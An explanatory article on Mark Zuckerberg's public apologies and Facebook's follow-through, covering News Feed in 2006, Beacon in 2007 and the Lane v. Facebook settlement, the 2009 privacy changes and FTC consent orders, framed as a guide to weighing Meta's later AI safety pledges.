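# Meta's public apologies and promised reforms, from News Feed in 2006 to the 2024 Senate hearing, and what they say about its AI safety pledges

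## Zuckerberg's record of apologies and how to judge what followed them

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook in 2004 as a student at Harvard, has run it ever since, and renamed the parent company Meta in 2021. Since 2006 he has repeatedly apologised in public for things the company did, usually while promising a fix. In this apology cycle, the company makes a product decision, people protest, and Zuckerberg apologises and promises a fix. What the company does next is the last step in the cycle. It gets the least press, but it matters most to anyone deciding how far to believe the next promise. Meta's promises now include AI safety pledges, the public statements it made in 2025 and 2026 about keeping its AI models from causing harm.

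Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, which supplied $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Users pay nothing for the main apps, which Meta (2026) said 3.60 billion people used on an average day in June. Meta sells advertisers these users' attention, and it can charge more when it knows more about the users. So a stricter privacy setting, or a feature that gets teenagers to log off earlier, may well reduce Meta's revenue. Zuckerberg denied in 2018 that this drives his choices, saying he bases decisions on what matters to Facebook's "community" and thinks much less about advertising. The sociologist Tufekci (2018), in *Why Zuckerberg’s 14-Year Apology Tour Hasn’t Fixed Facebook*, called that answer glib and named the business model as the main reason the apologies kept coming.

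### Who can overrule him

Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, which is what founder control means here. Each publicly traded Class A share carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, and Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B. He therefore controls roughly 13.5% of all shares but about 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8%. If every other shareholder voted against him, he would still win by about 61% to 39%.

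Outside shareholders have tried to replace Meta's share structure with one vote per share. The sponsors of a proposal to do so, whose text appears in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, say that 84% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2024. It still failed, and it failed again in May 2026, when Barchart (2026) reported the defeat of the shareholder proposals at the annual meeting. Meta's board opposed the change, arguing that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Meta does warn investors that the structure limits Class A holders' ability to influence corporate matters, according to a company statement quoted in a filing from ICCR (2026), a coalition of shareholder activists.

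Zuckerberg explained how the arrangement began to Acquired (2024), a business podcast. In 2006 Yahoo offered a billion dollars for Facebook, his whole management team wanted to sell, and the board tried to fire him. Afterwards he set up a structure that would make him harder to fire. The story is reasonable, and critics tend to overlook that a chief executive whom impatient investors cannot remove is free to keep an expensive promise. He is equally free to drop one, and he cannot then plausibly say that the board or the shareholders made him do it.

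### The apologies

Zuckerberg's public apologies, with a few statements that fall just short of one, run as follows.

- October 2003, Facemash. As a Harvard sophomore he built a site that asked visitors to choose the more attractive of two students, using photographs he had lifted from the university's residential directories. He apologised in a newspaper interview and in letters to campus groups, as Bernhard and Clarida, in *Ten Years Later, Facebook’s First Users Look Back at Site’s Earliest Days*, recount.
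- September 2006, News Feed. Facebook began gathering each user's activity into a stream for friends to read. "We really messed this one up," he wrote, in a post that NDTV (2018) quotes.
- 2007, Beacon. An advertising system told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. He apologised for "a bad job with this release".
- 2010, privacy settings. After Facebook made key types of personal information public, he wrote in *The Washington Post* that the company had "missed the mark" and promised simpler controls within weeks.
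- 2010, his early messages. A news site published texts in which Zuckerberg, at 19, had called Facebook's first users "dumb" for trusting him with their data. He said he "absolutely" regretted them, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg’s long apology tour*, an Associated Press history.
- November 2011, the federal settlement. On the day the government announced tighter oversight of Facebook's privacy practices, he published a 1,418-word essay that admitted "a bunch of mistakes" and reached the settlement only a third of the way in.
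- Yom Kippur 2017. On the Jewish day of atonement he asked forgiveness for the ways people had used his work to divide others.
- October 2017, Puerto Rico. He and a colleague gave a live virtual-reality tour of the island just after Hurricane Maria, and he called the effect "magical". He later apologised to anyone the video had offended.
- March and April 2018, Cambridge Analytica. Data on up to 87 million users had reached a political consultancy. He apologised on CNN, in newspaper advertisements and to Congress.
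- April 2018, Myanmar. He had credited Facebook's own systems with stopping messages that incited violence, when local organisations had reported them. He apologised to those organisations by letter.
- January 2024, the Senate. At a hearing on child safety he turned to face families whose children had come to harm through social media and told them he was sorry for what they had been through.

The number of Zuckerberg's apologies is not a measure of how many faults there were. Most heads of technology companies avoid unscripted public statements, as The Star points out, so his total partly reflects his willingness to speak. He also did not apologise for some faults. BuzzFeed News' *Is Mark Zuckerberg Sorry?*, a list from 2018, includes the suicides and the murder that people broadcast or posted through Facebook's video tools in 2017. Zuckerberg called them heartbreaking and announced 3,000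 more moderators, but did not say sorry.

By the autumn of 2024, some months after the Senate hearing, Zuckerberg had turned against apologizing. "I don't apologize anymore," he joked on stage to the podcast Acquired. He said that many criticisms of the company were legitimate, but that after the 2016 election he had mistaken a political problem for a corporate one and accepted blame for things Facebook had not caused. People looking for someone to blame, he argued, took each admission as an invitation to demand another. He called this a "20-year mistake". If he is right, some of the apologies admit more than he believed at the time and can't be treated as confessions. The independent findings of regulators and courts would then be better evidence of fault.

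Most of the smaller apologies included no promise that can be checked. Zuckerberg promised no fix for the Puerto Rico video, and nobody could say whether he had kept his Yom Kippur promise to "work to do better". The apologies for News Feed, Beacon and Cambridge Analytica each came with specific changes, so it is possible to check whether Facebook made them. The Senate apology promised less, but it concerned the gravest harm, and there is now a record of what Meta did next. The 2011 settlement belongs with these four because it made privacy promises legally binding, even though Zuckerberg never quite apologized for it. The 2010 promise of simpler controls should be considered with the settlement.

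### Sorry for the decision, or for the announcement

A company can apologise for what it did or for how it told people about it. The clearest example comes from Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command. Facebook had shown about 700,000 users either more positive or more negative posts to find out whether this changed the mood of their own posts. When the experiment came to light in 2014, Sandberg apologised that it had been "poorly communicated" but, as BuzzFeed News observed, did not apologise for running it.

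What counts as a fix depends on whether the fault was in the announcement or the decision. A company can fix a bad announcement by explaining the product better and leaving it in place, but it has to change or reverse a bad decision. A company that regrets its communication can therefore keep its word completely while continuing to do what people objected to. This isn't dishonest when the launch really was the problem, and people do sometimes come to like a change they hated when it arrived unexplained. But the users who protested may believe they have won more than they have.

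Real apologies often mix the two. In his letter about Facemash, Zuckerberg regretted his "neglect to consider how quickly the site would spread", which is regret about the consequences, not about taking the photographs. Harvard's disciplinary board had charged him over the photographs with breaching security, violating copyrights and violating individuals' privacy, according to The Harvard Crimson. Yet he also told the student paper that the privacy problems did not seem "surmountable", as Law & Crime reports. Although his wording was evasive, he addressed the decision itself by agreeing to keep the site closed.

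### What makes a promise worth something

Suppose a homeowner wants a new kitchen by June and asks a hundred builders, fifty of whom would finish on time. All hundred say they can do it, because they risk nothing by saying so. The homeowner has learned nothing from their answers, because the odds that any one builder will finish on time are still even.

Now suppose the homeowner asks each builder to sign a contract that takes $1,000 off the bill for every week of delay. A builder who expects to be late has a reason to refuse. If 45 of the punctual builders sign and only 15 of the late ones do, three in four of the signers will finish on time. The homeowner therefore learns more from a signature than from the spoken promise, and the penalty also gives the builder a reason to hurry.

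A promise of this second sort is a costly commitment, meaning that it is expensive or difficult to break because someone outside can detect a breach and punish it. Detection and punishment are both necessary. The homeowner can see whether there is a kitchen, but a Facebook user cannot see which outside companies have received her data, so a penalty for sharing it would do little unless somebody had the power to look. Plenty of people keep promises that nobody could enforce, but a listener should give such a promise little weight until someone has acted on it.

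Breaking promises can damage Meta's reputation, and Zuckerberg told Acquired that the company's brand might need another ten years to recover from the period after 2016. Tufekci thought the penalty was small, because users could not take their network of friends to a rival and Facebook had copied or bought the serious rivals. Meta's daily users still grew by 3% in the year to June 2026, which supports her view somewhat, though the number might have grown more if Zuckerberg had kept his promises. His control of Meta as its founder also makes him less likely than most chief executives to lose his job for repeatedly breaking his word.

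The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase from its governing statute that *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement* (Fair, 2023) sets out. A company that promises privacy and does not provide it has deceived its customers, which is how the FTC, a consumer-protection agency, came to supervise Facebook.

Most such cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company's future conduct, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. The FTC investigates, generally in private, and negotiates terms with the company. It then publishes the proposed order for public comment and can make it final after 30 days, according to Mike Young Law. The company often pays nothing at this stage because, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's account of advertising cases, the FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deception,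 though it can seek a fine for breach of a consent order. A 2017 guide from IAPP, the privacy profession's association, lists bad publicity among the main drawbacks of settling.

Without an FTC order, a company that breaks a privacy promise risks embarrassment, but under one it can also be fined up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum that National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) still listed in February 2026. Whether that would deter a company of Meta's size depends on how violations are counted. If a company continues to disobey an order, each day is a separate violation, according to Mondaq. A year of one continuing breach would then come to about $19.4 million, which Meta takes in as revenue in about forty minutes. If a court instead treated every misled user as a separate violation, the maximum for a million users would be $53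 billion. Much of an order's force therefore depends on what the FTC is willing to allege and what it can prove.

### Five questions for each case

1. What did Zuckerberg or the company admit? The wording shows whether he regretted the decision, the announcement or only the upset, and findings from outside the company show whether he admitted too little or, as he now thinks of some cases, too much.
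2. What did they promise? "We will add a control that does this by that date" can fail. "We will do better" cannot, which is why it is worth so little.
3. Did the company deliver it, on time and in full?
4. Did it last? A company can deliver a control and remove it three years later, or keep the control and bring the fault back in another product. This return of the same kind of fault is recurrence, and the answer depends heavily on how broadly one draws the "kind". Tufekci saw "basically the same betrayal" over fourteen years; a defender of Meta could say that no two of the products worked alike. A fair test is whether the promised fix, had the company kept to it, would have prevented the later fault.
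5. Who could enforce it? For some promises the answer is a regulator with the power to inspect and to fine. For others it is journalists and angry users, who can embarrass the company but cannot compel it, and for a few it is nobody except Zuckerberg.

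## The 2006 apology for News Feed

Before September 2006, Facebook users had to open a friend's profile to see what the friend was doing. On 5 September, the company added News Feed, a running list of headlines about friends' recent activity, to every user's homepage. VentureBeat (2006) gave the example of learning that a secret crush was single again. Each profile also gained a Mini-Feed, which listed that person's recent activity for anyone allowed to view the page.

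Hoadley, Xu and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy as information access and illusory control*, describe this as a move from "pull" to "push". Suppose a student has 200 friends and one of them becomes single. Before News Feed, she might have had to open all 200 profiles and remember what each had shown last time to find out. News Feed told her and everyone else on that friend's list, whether or not they had tried to find out.

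Facebook's product manager, Ruchi Sanghvi, wrote that the feeds "do not give out any information that wasn't already visible", according to the student newspaper Technician. This was mostly right. Facebook had not changed its privacy settings, and News Feed showed updates only to friends, whereas by default anyone in a user's college network could open their profile. UCLA's network had 50,400 people, according to a later count in The Nation's *About Facebook*.

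But a profile showed only its current state, so visitors could not see when its owner had changed it or what she had deleted unless they had looked before. The feeds showed changes, and Mini-Feed added the time. For anyone who had not been checking profiles constantly, this was effectively new information.

### The protest

Users formed a group called Students Against Facebook News Feed, which had nearly 100,000 members within a day, according to Arrington (2006), in *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies*. Others started a petition and called for a boycott on 12 September. By 8 September the main group had almost 700,000 members, almost 8% of Facebook users, according to a figure repeated in the blog post *The Faces Have Spoken and the Book Listens*. The Nation also reports 700,000 protesters, out of roughly 9 million users.

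Zuckerberg and Sanghvi later remembered the protest as larger. On News Feed's tenth anniversary, Zuckerberg wrote that about a million people had protested and threatened to quit, according to Domain-b's *One million threatened to quit Facebook when News Feed appeared* (2016). Sanghvi recalled about 10% of users threatening to delete their accounts or boycott the service, according to Fortune (2016). The figure of 700,000 is safer because it dates from the week of the protest, though the group may have kept growing.

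Either number overstates the anger somewhat, because the feed was spreading the protest. When a student joined the group, Facebook announced it to her friends with a link to join too, according to a textbook from Saylor Academy. Joining took so little effort that it was weak evidence a student would follow through on a threat to quit. Still, it's hard to think of another product whose customers organised against it on that scale in three days.

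### Two posts in three days

Zuckerberg replied on the first evening in a post titled "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." He wrote that Facebook had not taken away any privacy options and that nobody could see anything they could not have seen before. He also said it was not broadcasting what users did but sharing it "with people who care about what you do—your friends". Fortune (2016), in another anniversary article, found his irritation hard to miss. Hoadley and colleagues call the post an apology, but the passages they quote do not contain one. Zuckerberg was defending the decision and treating the reaction as a misunderstanding.

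Zuckerberg apologized on 8 September in an open letter that users saw when they logged in. The blog post *Facebook Eating Crow* (2006) preserves the text. He admitted that Facebook had explained the new features badly and had done "an even worse job of giving you control of them". He used the word "sorry" only for the second error, the failure to build "the proper privacy controls right away", which he called "a big mistake on our part".

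So in the letter he expressed regret about more than the announcement, and admitted that launching without controls was a fault in the product. But he conceded nothing on the main decision, to collect everyone's activity and push it to their friends without asking first. He did not offer to withdraw the feed or to let people leave it. He was also open about his position, inviting users to an online discussion in Free Flow of Information on the Internet, a group he had founded about a week earlier "because that's what I believe in".

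Arrington, who liked the feeds and thought the protesters were mistaken, had suggested two days earlier that Facebook make both optional. He expected people who opted out to notice that their friends were paying them less attention, and to opt back in. Facebook did not try this, so nobody knows how many users would have chosen the feed in 2006.

### What the new controls stopped

Zuckerberg wrote that his programmers had been "coding nonstop for two days", and the controls went live with the letter. This is unusual among his apologies, because users could open the new privacy page and try the fix immediately.

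The page had a separate setting for each kind of story. In its press release, Facebook (2006) listed the actions a user could now keep out of both feeds:

- removing profile information or a relationship status
- posting on a friend's "wall" or on a discussion board
- commenting on a note or photo
- adding a friend
- leaving a group or a network

Users could also remove the times from their Mini-Feed. Facebook's list of settings includes leaving a group but not joining one, though the list may be incomplete because Facebook introduced it with the word "including".

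The controls did not let users switch the feeds off entirely, as Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed* records. One user who tried the controls page that day wrote in the blog post *Facebook Update* (2006) that he could cut his own feed to a bare minimum, but could not hide it completely or hide other people's. Blocking a story also left the underlying information on the profile for anyone who came to look, as Internet News' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* explained. Blocking therefore roughly restored the position before 5 September, which is what most protesters wanted.

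The last limit was that Facebook kept publishing each kind of story by default until the user found the page and blocked it. In *Facebook and Data Control*, the security writer Schneier (2006) urged companies like Facebook to think carefully about their defaults, because defaults have an enormous effect on what people come to regard as private. The Nation reported that four in five users never changed the default that opened their profile to their whole network.

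Hoadley and colleagues give Facebook more credit than this. They say the new options let members opt out of the feed, and that the company took the feed down while it built them. Neither Zuckerberg's letter nor the press release mentions a takedown, though Facebook would have had good reason to tell the protesters if it had pulled the feature.

Facebook made one promise about the future, listing things that, in Zuckerberg's words, it "will never let any other person know about". These included whose profiles and photos a user looked at, private messages, and which friend requests a user had turned down. This promise was better than most of his because it was specific enough to be broken. But no FTC order bound Facebook in 2006, and only its users were watching whether it kept its word.

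### Why people minded

That same week, the researcher danah boyd published an essay on why users protested even though the information was already there. Boing Boing's *danah boyd on Facebook's "privacy trainwreck"* (2006) reprinted a passage in which she argued that technologists treat privacy as binary, with a fact either exposed or not. By that standard, News Feed had not changed anyone's privacy. But for her, privacy is about how vulnerable people feel, and users had felt "icky" for two reasons. Some felt exposed because friends were now watching things they had done out of general view. Others felt invaded by a stream of news about acquaintances that they had not asked for.

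The Nation reports that she compared the exposure to shouting over loud music in a bar when the music stops and everyone stares. The speaker had said nothing secret, and anyone standing close could have heard it, but he had relied on the noise to keep others from hearing. In the later journal version, *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck*, boyd (2008) called this experience the cost of "social convergence". Michael Zimmer, then a doctoral candidate at New York University, made a similar point at the time without appealing to users' feelings. He argued that Facebook had affected privacy simply by changing how personal information flowed.

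Hoadley and colleagues tested some of this with a survey. About a month after the launch, they wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen students and staff at Penn State, and 290 replied. Of these, 172 used Facebook, and nine in ten of those users were undergraduates.

| What the 172 Facebook users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reacted negatively when they first found out about the feed | 68% |
| Reacted "very negatively" | 29% |
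| Reacted positively | 9% |
| Uncomfortable, a month on, with the information the feeds gave | 49% |
| Agreed the same information was available before but had become easier to get | 66% |
| Now less willing to reveal information about themselves | 55.5% |
| Had changed their privacy settings since the launch | 49.4% |

Two-thirds of these users therefore accepted Facebook's factual claim, but many still disliked the feed. That counts against the idea in Zuckerberg's first post that people had misunderstood. Eighty percent also did not agree that they had protested partly because others did, though this result deserves less weight because people are poor judges of what influences them.

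The users who changed their settings had more friends than those who did not, but updated their profiles no more often. Hoadley and colleagues take this to mean that people worried less about what they had posted than about how many others were likely to see it, which fits boyd's bar analogy.

The survey found no former Facebook members. Its questions went to current users, and the other 118 people who replied had either never joined Facebook or never heard of it. Sanghvi remembered one user in ten threatening to leave. If that many had left, about 19 of them should have been among the people who replied. Those who quit may have thrown the survey away, but mass departures look very unlikely.

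The study covered only one university, fewer than a third of those asked replied, and they were recalling a first reaction from a month before. One of its larger conclusions is that there would have been much less outcry if Facebook had released the controls together with the feed. That is plausible, and Zuckerberg evidently thought so, but the study can't support it because it had no group of users who received both at once. Calling the loss of control that people felt "illusory" also concedes too much to Facebook. If a user's friends would never have noticed a change to her profile before, and she now knows that all of them will, she has lost something real even if her settings are the same.

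### Were the protesters wrong?

On one reading they were. Arrington predicted on the second day that if the feed had been there from the start, users would have screamed at its removal. Within about a year Facebook's chief privacy officer, Chris Kelly, told The Nation that students came up to him on campuses to say they had "hated" the feed and now "can't live without it". By September 2008 the blog post *Facebook Stalking* (2008) already treated it as a familiar story that the uproar quietened and people got used to the feed. Zuckerberg was still telling the story this way in 2024, when he told Acquired that social networks before 2006 were basically profiles and that "today it's like hard to imagine any social product without a feed".

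This is very hard to dispute as a judgement of the product. Facebook also does not appear to have launched the feed to make quick money. Arrington praised the company at the time for launching a feature that would cut its page views, since people no longer had to click through their friends' profiles.

It is a weaker argument about the protest. By The Nation's figures, Facebook grew from roughly 9 million users to 58 million in a little over a year, so more than four in five of the later users had never known the site without a feed. Their contentment is little evidence of whether the original members changed their minds. Kelly's students did, but he was hardly a neutral source. Those who stayed also had the controls that the protest had won, and they had adapted. More than half of the Penn State users had become warier about what they revealed, while Hoadley and colleagues observe that others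 began to write updates as announcements. People can come to accept a change, and even enjoy it, and still have been right that the company should have asked them first.

The less flattering reading is that Facebook learned that if the chief executive apologises, outrage passes and the company can keep the product. The events fit this reading. The Nation describes protests that "quickly subsided" once Facebook provided more privacy options, while the feed became the centre of the site. In his anniversary post Zuckerberg called News Feed "one of my favorite stories from Facebook's history", and people don't usually describe a big mistake that way. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Zuckerberg could have learned a better lesson from the same events. *The Faces Have Spoken and the Book Listens* congratulated Facebook on 8 September for listening, and its author believed the company had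 learned its lesson. That week Zuckerberg told a newspaper, in an interview Hoadley and colleagues quote, that "the more control you can give people the better".

The two readings are compatible, and the second is more worrying if the first is true. A company that apologises, holds its ground and turns out to have built something people want has good reason to discount the next protest, even a justified one. Facebook's next big sharing feature, Beacon, is better evidence of the lesson it drew than anything Zuckerberg said about News Feed. Beacon launched fourteen months after the apology and again published what people did unless they stopped it. This did not break Zuckerberg's promise. He had promised and delivered controls for News Feed and Mini-Feed, but he had not promised that later products would launch with proper controls.

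## The 2007 apology for Beacon

Facebook launched Beacon in New York on 6 November 2007. Beacon published what people did on other companies' websites, as News Feed had done with their activity on Facebook. Facebook (2007) announced 44 partner sites, including the film-rental chain Blockbuster and the discount retailer Overstock, and called Beacon "a core element" of its new advertising system. Each partner chose which actions to report, such as a purchase or a high score in a game. Advertisers could run an ad beside the notice that a user's friends saw. Zuckerberg likened this to a "recommendation from a trusted friend" (Story and Stone, 2007, *Facebook Retreats on Online Tracking*).

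### Sean Lane's ring

That November Sean Lane, a 28-year-old project manager in Massachusetts, bought his wife a diamond ring from Overstock for Christmas. He had told her not to expect jewellery. HeraldNet's *Facebook tweaks ad system after spoiled surprise* (2007) describes how she found out, and court papers explain the mechanism.

1. Overstock's website reported the purchase to Facebook. A cookie, a small file that Facebook had stored on Lane's computer, linked the purchase to his account.
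2. A box popped up that would have let him keep the purchase off his profile. It vanished after about ten seconds, by the account of Chief Justice John Roberts (2013), in *Marek v. Lane*.
3. Lane did not decline, and Facebook treated his silence as consent.
4. Facebook published a headline announcing that Lane had bought a "14k White Gold 1/5 ct Diamond Eternity Flower Ring" from Overstock. About 720 people could see it, including 500 classmates from Columbia University. So could his wife.
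5. Within two hours she sent him a message asking who the ring was for. The notice linked to Overstock's page, which showed a 51% discount.

Other accounts say the box stayed on screen longer, for about 20 seconds according to AP's *Facebook to end Beacon tracking tool in settlement* (2009) and about 30 according to the digital-rights group EFF. Facebook lengthened the display time during the protest, which may explain the difference. Even at 30 seconds, a customer who had switched windows or answered the phone could miss the box. Charlene Li, an industry analyst, told Story and Stone that she never saw one before Facebook told her friends she had bought a table.

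In its launch announcement, Facebook had said that users would get a prompt asking whether they wanted to share, and that friends would see the activity "if they do". Most people would take that to mean that Facebook needed their consent before sharing. Users also could opt out of only one site at a time.

### A smaller protest that won more

The liberal campaign group MoveOn.org started a petition against Beacon on 20 November. It had more than 5,000 signatures by the next day (Mark, 2007, *Facebook Users Light a Beacon of Protest*) and more than 50,000 by the 29th. That was about 0.1% of Facebook's users, whereas almost 8% had joined the main group against News Feed in 2006.

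Facebook's executives at first expected users to come around to Beacon as they had to News Feed. Chamath Palihapitiya, a vice president, reminded Story and Stone that users had come to like News Feed despite the protest. "After a while, they fall in love with them," he said of new features. He also ruled out a switch to turn Beacon off entirely. This is direct evidence that at least one senior executive had learned from 2006 to wait for the anger to pass. But the comparison was poor, because News Feed gave people news of their friends, which many of them wanted, while a user got very little from having Facebook announce her own shopping.

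On the evening of 29 November, Facebook conceded the main point and said Beacon would publish nothing unless the user clicked "OK". It also left MoveOn's supporters a message saying it was sorry if it had "spoiled some of your holiday gift-giving plans".

The protesters probably won this much because Beacon depended on other companies. Overstock had already decided to stop running it until Facebook asked for consent, and two privacy groups were preparing complaints to the FTC. News Feed's critics had no such allies because Facebook could run that feature by itself. But a few days later, *Some Facebook Partners Bail on Beacon* (Boulton, 2007) described the partners' reactions as mixed.

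### What Zuckerberg admitted and promised

Zuckerberg apologised on 5 December, 29 days after the launch, in a letter published as Facebook's *Announcement* (2007). He wrote that the company had made many mistakes in building Beacon and "even more with how we've handled them", chiefly by taking too long to change it. He also faulted Beacon's design for sharing information by default, even when someone "forgot to decline".

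This went further than the News Feed letter, in which he had regretted the missing controls but not the default. The word "forgot" still favors Facebook, because Lane had not known there was anything to decline. The Beacon letter also doesn't mention advertising and presents Beacon as a way to help friends share information. Lane told the Los Angeles Times that this explanation rang hollow, though he praised the changes and credited Facebook with listening.

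Zuckerberg made three commitments:

- Facebook would publish only what a user had explicitly approved. This rule had been in force since the previous week.
- Users could turn Beacon off completely, with a control that went live that day.
- If a user declined to share an action or turned Beacon off, Facebook "won't store those actions even when partners send them".

Facebook delivered the two visible fixes immediately, as it had in 2006. The second reversed Palihapitiya's refusal less than a week earlier. One user, Ginger McCall, later said that Beacon had disclosed her film rentals even after Facebook began requiring explicit approval. No court ruled on whether the new version worked properly.

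### The data that still reached Facebook

The third commitment implied that partner sites would keep sending Facebook information about people who had refused. Stefan Berteau, a security researcher at the software company Computer Associates, had shown in late November that they were doing this. He saved three recipes on the cooking site Epicurious, then checked the records of what his computer had sent. EFF reproduces his description of the test.

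| Recipe | Berteau's Facebook status | Beacon's prompt | Data sent to Facebook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Logged in | He clicked "No thanks" | Yes |
| Second | Window closed, but not logged out | He clicked "No thanks" | Yes |
| Third | Logged out, in a new browser session | None appeared | Yes |

Each time, the data included his Facebook account name and what he had just done. The third result troubled him most, because Beacon had given him no sign that anything was happening.

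Facebook's privacy department had told Berteau that while he was logged out, "no actions you have taken on other websites can be sent to Facebook", according to *CA Fires Another Shot Across Beacon's Bow*. After he and his colleague Ben Googins published their results, Facebook acknowledged that it received such data and said it deleted it. It explained that some information had to arrive before it could tell whether a user was logged in. Googins agreed that Facebook needed some data, but said it could manage with a fraction of what it was collecting. The researchers also found that Facebook received data about people who had deactivated their accounts or never had one, which Digital Trends said contradicted the company's public statements.

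The off switch did not stop any of this. On the day of the apology, StopBadware's *Facebook responds to privacy concerns, but some still remain* praised the company for acting fairly quickly and for agreeing to disclose the transfers on its help pages. But Facebook still did not tell users on the opt-out screens that the data would be sent anyway.

The new controls were a good fix for users worried about what their friends might learn. Users who did not want Facebook itself to know what they bought had to trust the company to delete the information. No evidence has emerged that Facebook broke its promise not to store it, but nobody outside the company could check what happened on its servers. Berteau could only watch the data leave his own computer.

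### The lawsuit and the $9.5 million

Beacon continued for nearly two years after the apology. In early 2008, Zuckerberg was still telling *60 Minutes* that it would be "a really good thing" (Sarno, 2009, *Facebook retires once-embarrassing Beacon advertising system*). In 2011, he described Beacon as a mistake.

In August 2008 Lane and 18 others sued Facebook and several of its partners on behalf of everyone whose activities Beacon had disclosed before Facebook began asking for consent. Their most threatening claim relied on a federal law that lets customers collect $2,500 when a video-rental business reveals what they rented. Facebook announced in September 2009 that it had agreed to end Beacon and pay $9.5 million. It denied any wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves $9.5-million settlement of lawsuit over Facebook’s Beacon program*. Companies that settle usually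 deny wrongdoing, but the denial shows how little Zuckerberg had legally conceded by apologizing.

The lawyers for the users received about $2.4 million in fees and costs, and the named plaintiffs received small payments. About $6.5 million went to a new charity, the Digital Trust Foundation, to pay for education about online privacy. The rest of the 3.66 million class members received no money. Courts call this arrangement *cy pres*, meaning "as near as possible", and allow it when sharing out the money would cost too much. Each person's share would have been about $1.77, and even the users who objected to the settlement agreed that paying it was impractical.

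Their complaint about the total was more serious. At $2,500 each, $9.5 million would have covered only 3,800 people, or about one in a thousand of the class. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the settlement by two votes to one. Judge Procter Hug (2012) wrote for the majority in *Lane v. Facebook* that the users' legal theories were untested and that Blockbuster, one of the few defendants the video law might cover, was close to bankruptcy. The trial judge had also counted it in the settlement's favour that only four people objected and 108 opted out. That is weak evidence of approval, since most people had no money at stake and so had little reason to study the notice.

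Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting from Hug's opinion, found two worse faults in the terms. The lawsuit had covered only the weeks before Facebook asked for consent, but the settlement also wiped out claims from the much longer period afterwards and paid those users nothing for them. And although Facebook promised to end Beacon permanently, the agreement defined Beacon as a program "bearing the 'Beacon' name". Hug thought the promise had value because without it Facebook could have revived Beacon whenever it liked. Kleinfeld has the better argument, since the users' own lawyer conceded in court that Facebook could bring back the same system under another name.

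The other dispute was about the foundation, because Facebook's director of public policy held one of the three seats on its board. Nonprofit Quarterly warned that Facebook could veto anything important, but it could not veto grants, which needed only two votes. Six judges made a better criticism in 2013, when they dissented from the Ninth Circuit's refusal to rehear *Lane v. Facebook* before the full court. They pointed out that the foundation could teach people to choose strong passwords but could not protect them from "Facebook's deliberate misconduct". Public Citizen, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented some of the objectors, said the settlement left users "worse off than if this case had never been brought".

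The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 4 November 2013. Roberts agreed because the objectors had attacked the details of one settlement, and he wanted a case that raised the question of when courts should allow *cy pres* awards at all. But in a separate statement he was scathing about the deal. Most of "Beacon's victims", he wrote, had received neither damages nor an order that would stop Facebook from doing the same thing again. For some $3 million in payments and a foundation in which it would "play a major role", Facebook had shielded itself from every class claim over Beacon. The statement has no force as a ruling, but in it Roberts said the Court might need to set limits on such awards in future.

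The foundation did spend the money on privacy and safety. One of its directors wrote in LarrysWorld's *Digital Trust Foundation seeking proposals regarding online privacy, safety and security* that it operated independently of Facebook and had set aside $1 million for teaching young people about privacy. The foundation finished making grants by June 2015. The privacy group EPIC had complained in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Contested Facebook Settlement* (2013) that the deal gave class members no benefits, but in *Cy Pres Awards* it now lists the case among those in which courts approved EPIC as a recipient. Some of the money evidently went to Facebook's critics, even though the company had a seat on the foundation's board.

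### What ended Beacon, and what survived

Six days before Zuckerberg apologised, the protest had already ended the version of Beacon that exposed Lane's ring. In his letter, he tried to save the rest. Users now had to choose to share their purchases, and AP reported that the service "never really caught on". The objectors argued that it was already dormant when Facebook agreed to close it. Yet the first settlement talks had stalled over whether Facebook should end Beacon permanently, so the company was protecting something. Given the final wording, that was probably its freedom to build similar products. Most likely, the consent rule left Beacon with little commercial value and the lawsuit ended it, though its bad reputation may also have kept users away.

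Facebook kept the idea of sharing activity from other websites in Facebook Connect, which it opened to websites generally in December 2008, while the lawsuit was still running (Facebook, 2008). Connect let people log in to other sites with their Facebook accounts and share what they did there through News Feed. Users now started the exchange by choosing to log in, and AP judged that this gave them the control that Beacon had not. To Zuckerberg's credit, Facebook applied much the same principle to Beacon's successor, although his promise of explicit consent had covered only Beacon.

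Facebook was less careful by September 2011, when it introduced "frictionless sharing". According to *This is how Facebook tracks you* (Cubrilovic, 2011), applications could now post to a user's timeline without any action on her part. Even if she had approved the application beforehand, that was weaker consent than approving each story, as Beacon had come to require.

Cubrilovic also found that Facebook could still track people on other websites after they logged out, because it altered its cookies instead of deleting them. According to IAPP (2011), Facebook replied that it quickly deleted the data, which was almost exactly what it had told Berteau four years earlier. According to EPIC's *In re Facebook II*, an appeals court later held that Facebook's tracking of people on other sites might violate federal wiretap law. None of this broke the 2007 promise, which concerned only what Facebook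 stored from Beacon; Zuckerberg had never said that the company would stop receiving the data.

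## The 2009 privacy changes and the federal settlement of 2011

In December 2009 Facebook made its users' friend lists public, overriding the settings of people who had chosen to hide theirs. In 2006 it had defended News Feed by pointing out that it had not changed anyone's privacy settings.

Facebook (2009) announced the change on 9 December as "a new standard in user control". Part of it did give users more control, since they could now choose an audience for each post. The company also abolished its regional networks, some of which, such as Australia and Turkey, had millions of members. EFF, which had long asked for control over individual posts, praised both steps.

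Every user then had to click through a series of screens that offered a choice between "Old Settings" and Facebook's recommended settings for ten types of information, such as photos or birthday. The recommended settings were already selected for users who had never changed theirs, and for status updates Facebook recommended sharing with everyone on the internet. According to IAPP's *More than one third of Facebook users reviewed privacy settings* (2010), Facebook's director of public policy said that 35% of its 350 million users customised their settings, which he called "an extraordinary number". That was a high figure for a privacy page, but nearly 230 million users had not customised theirs.

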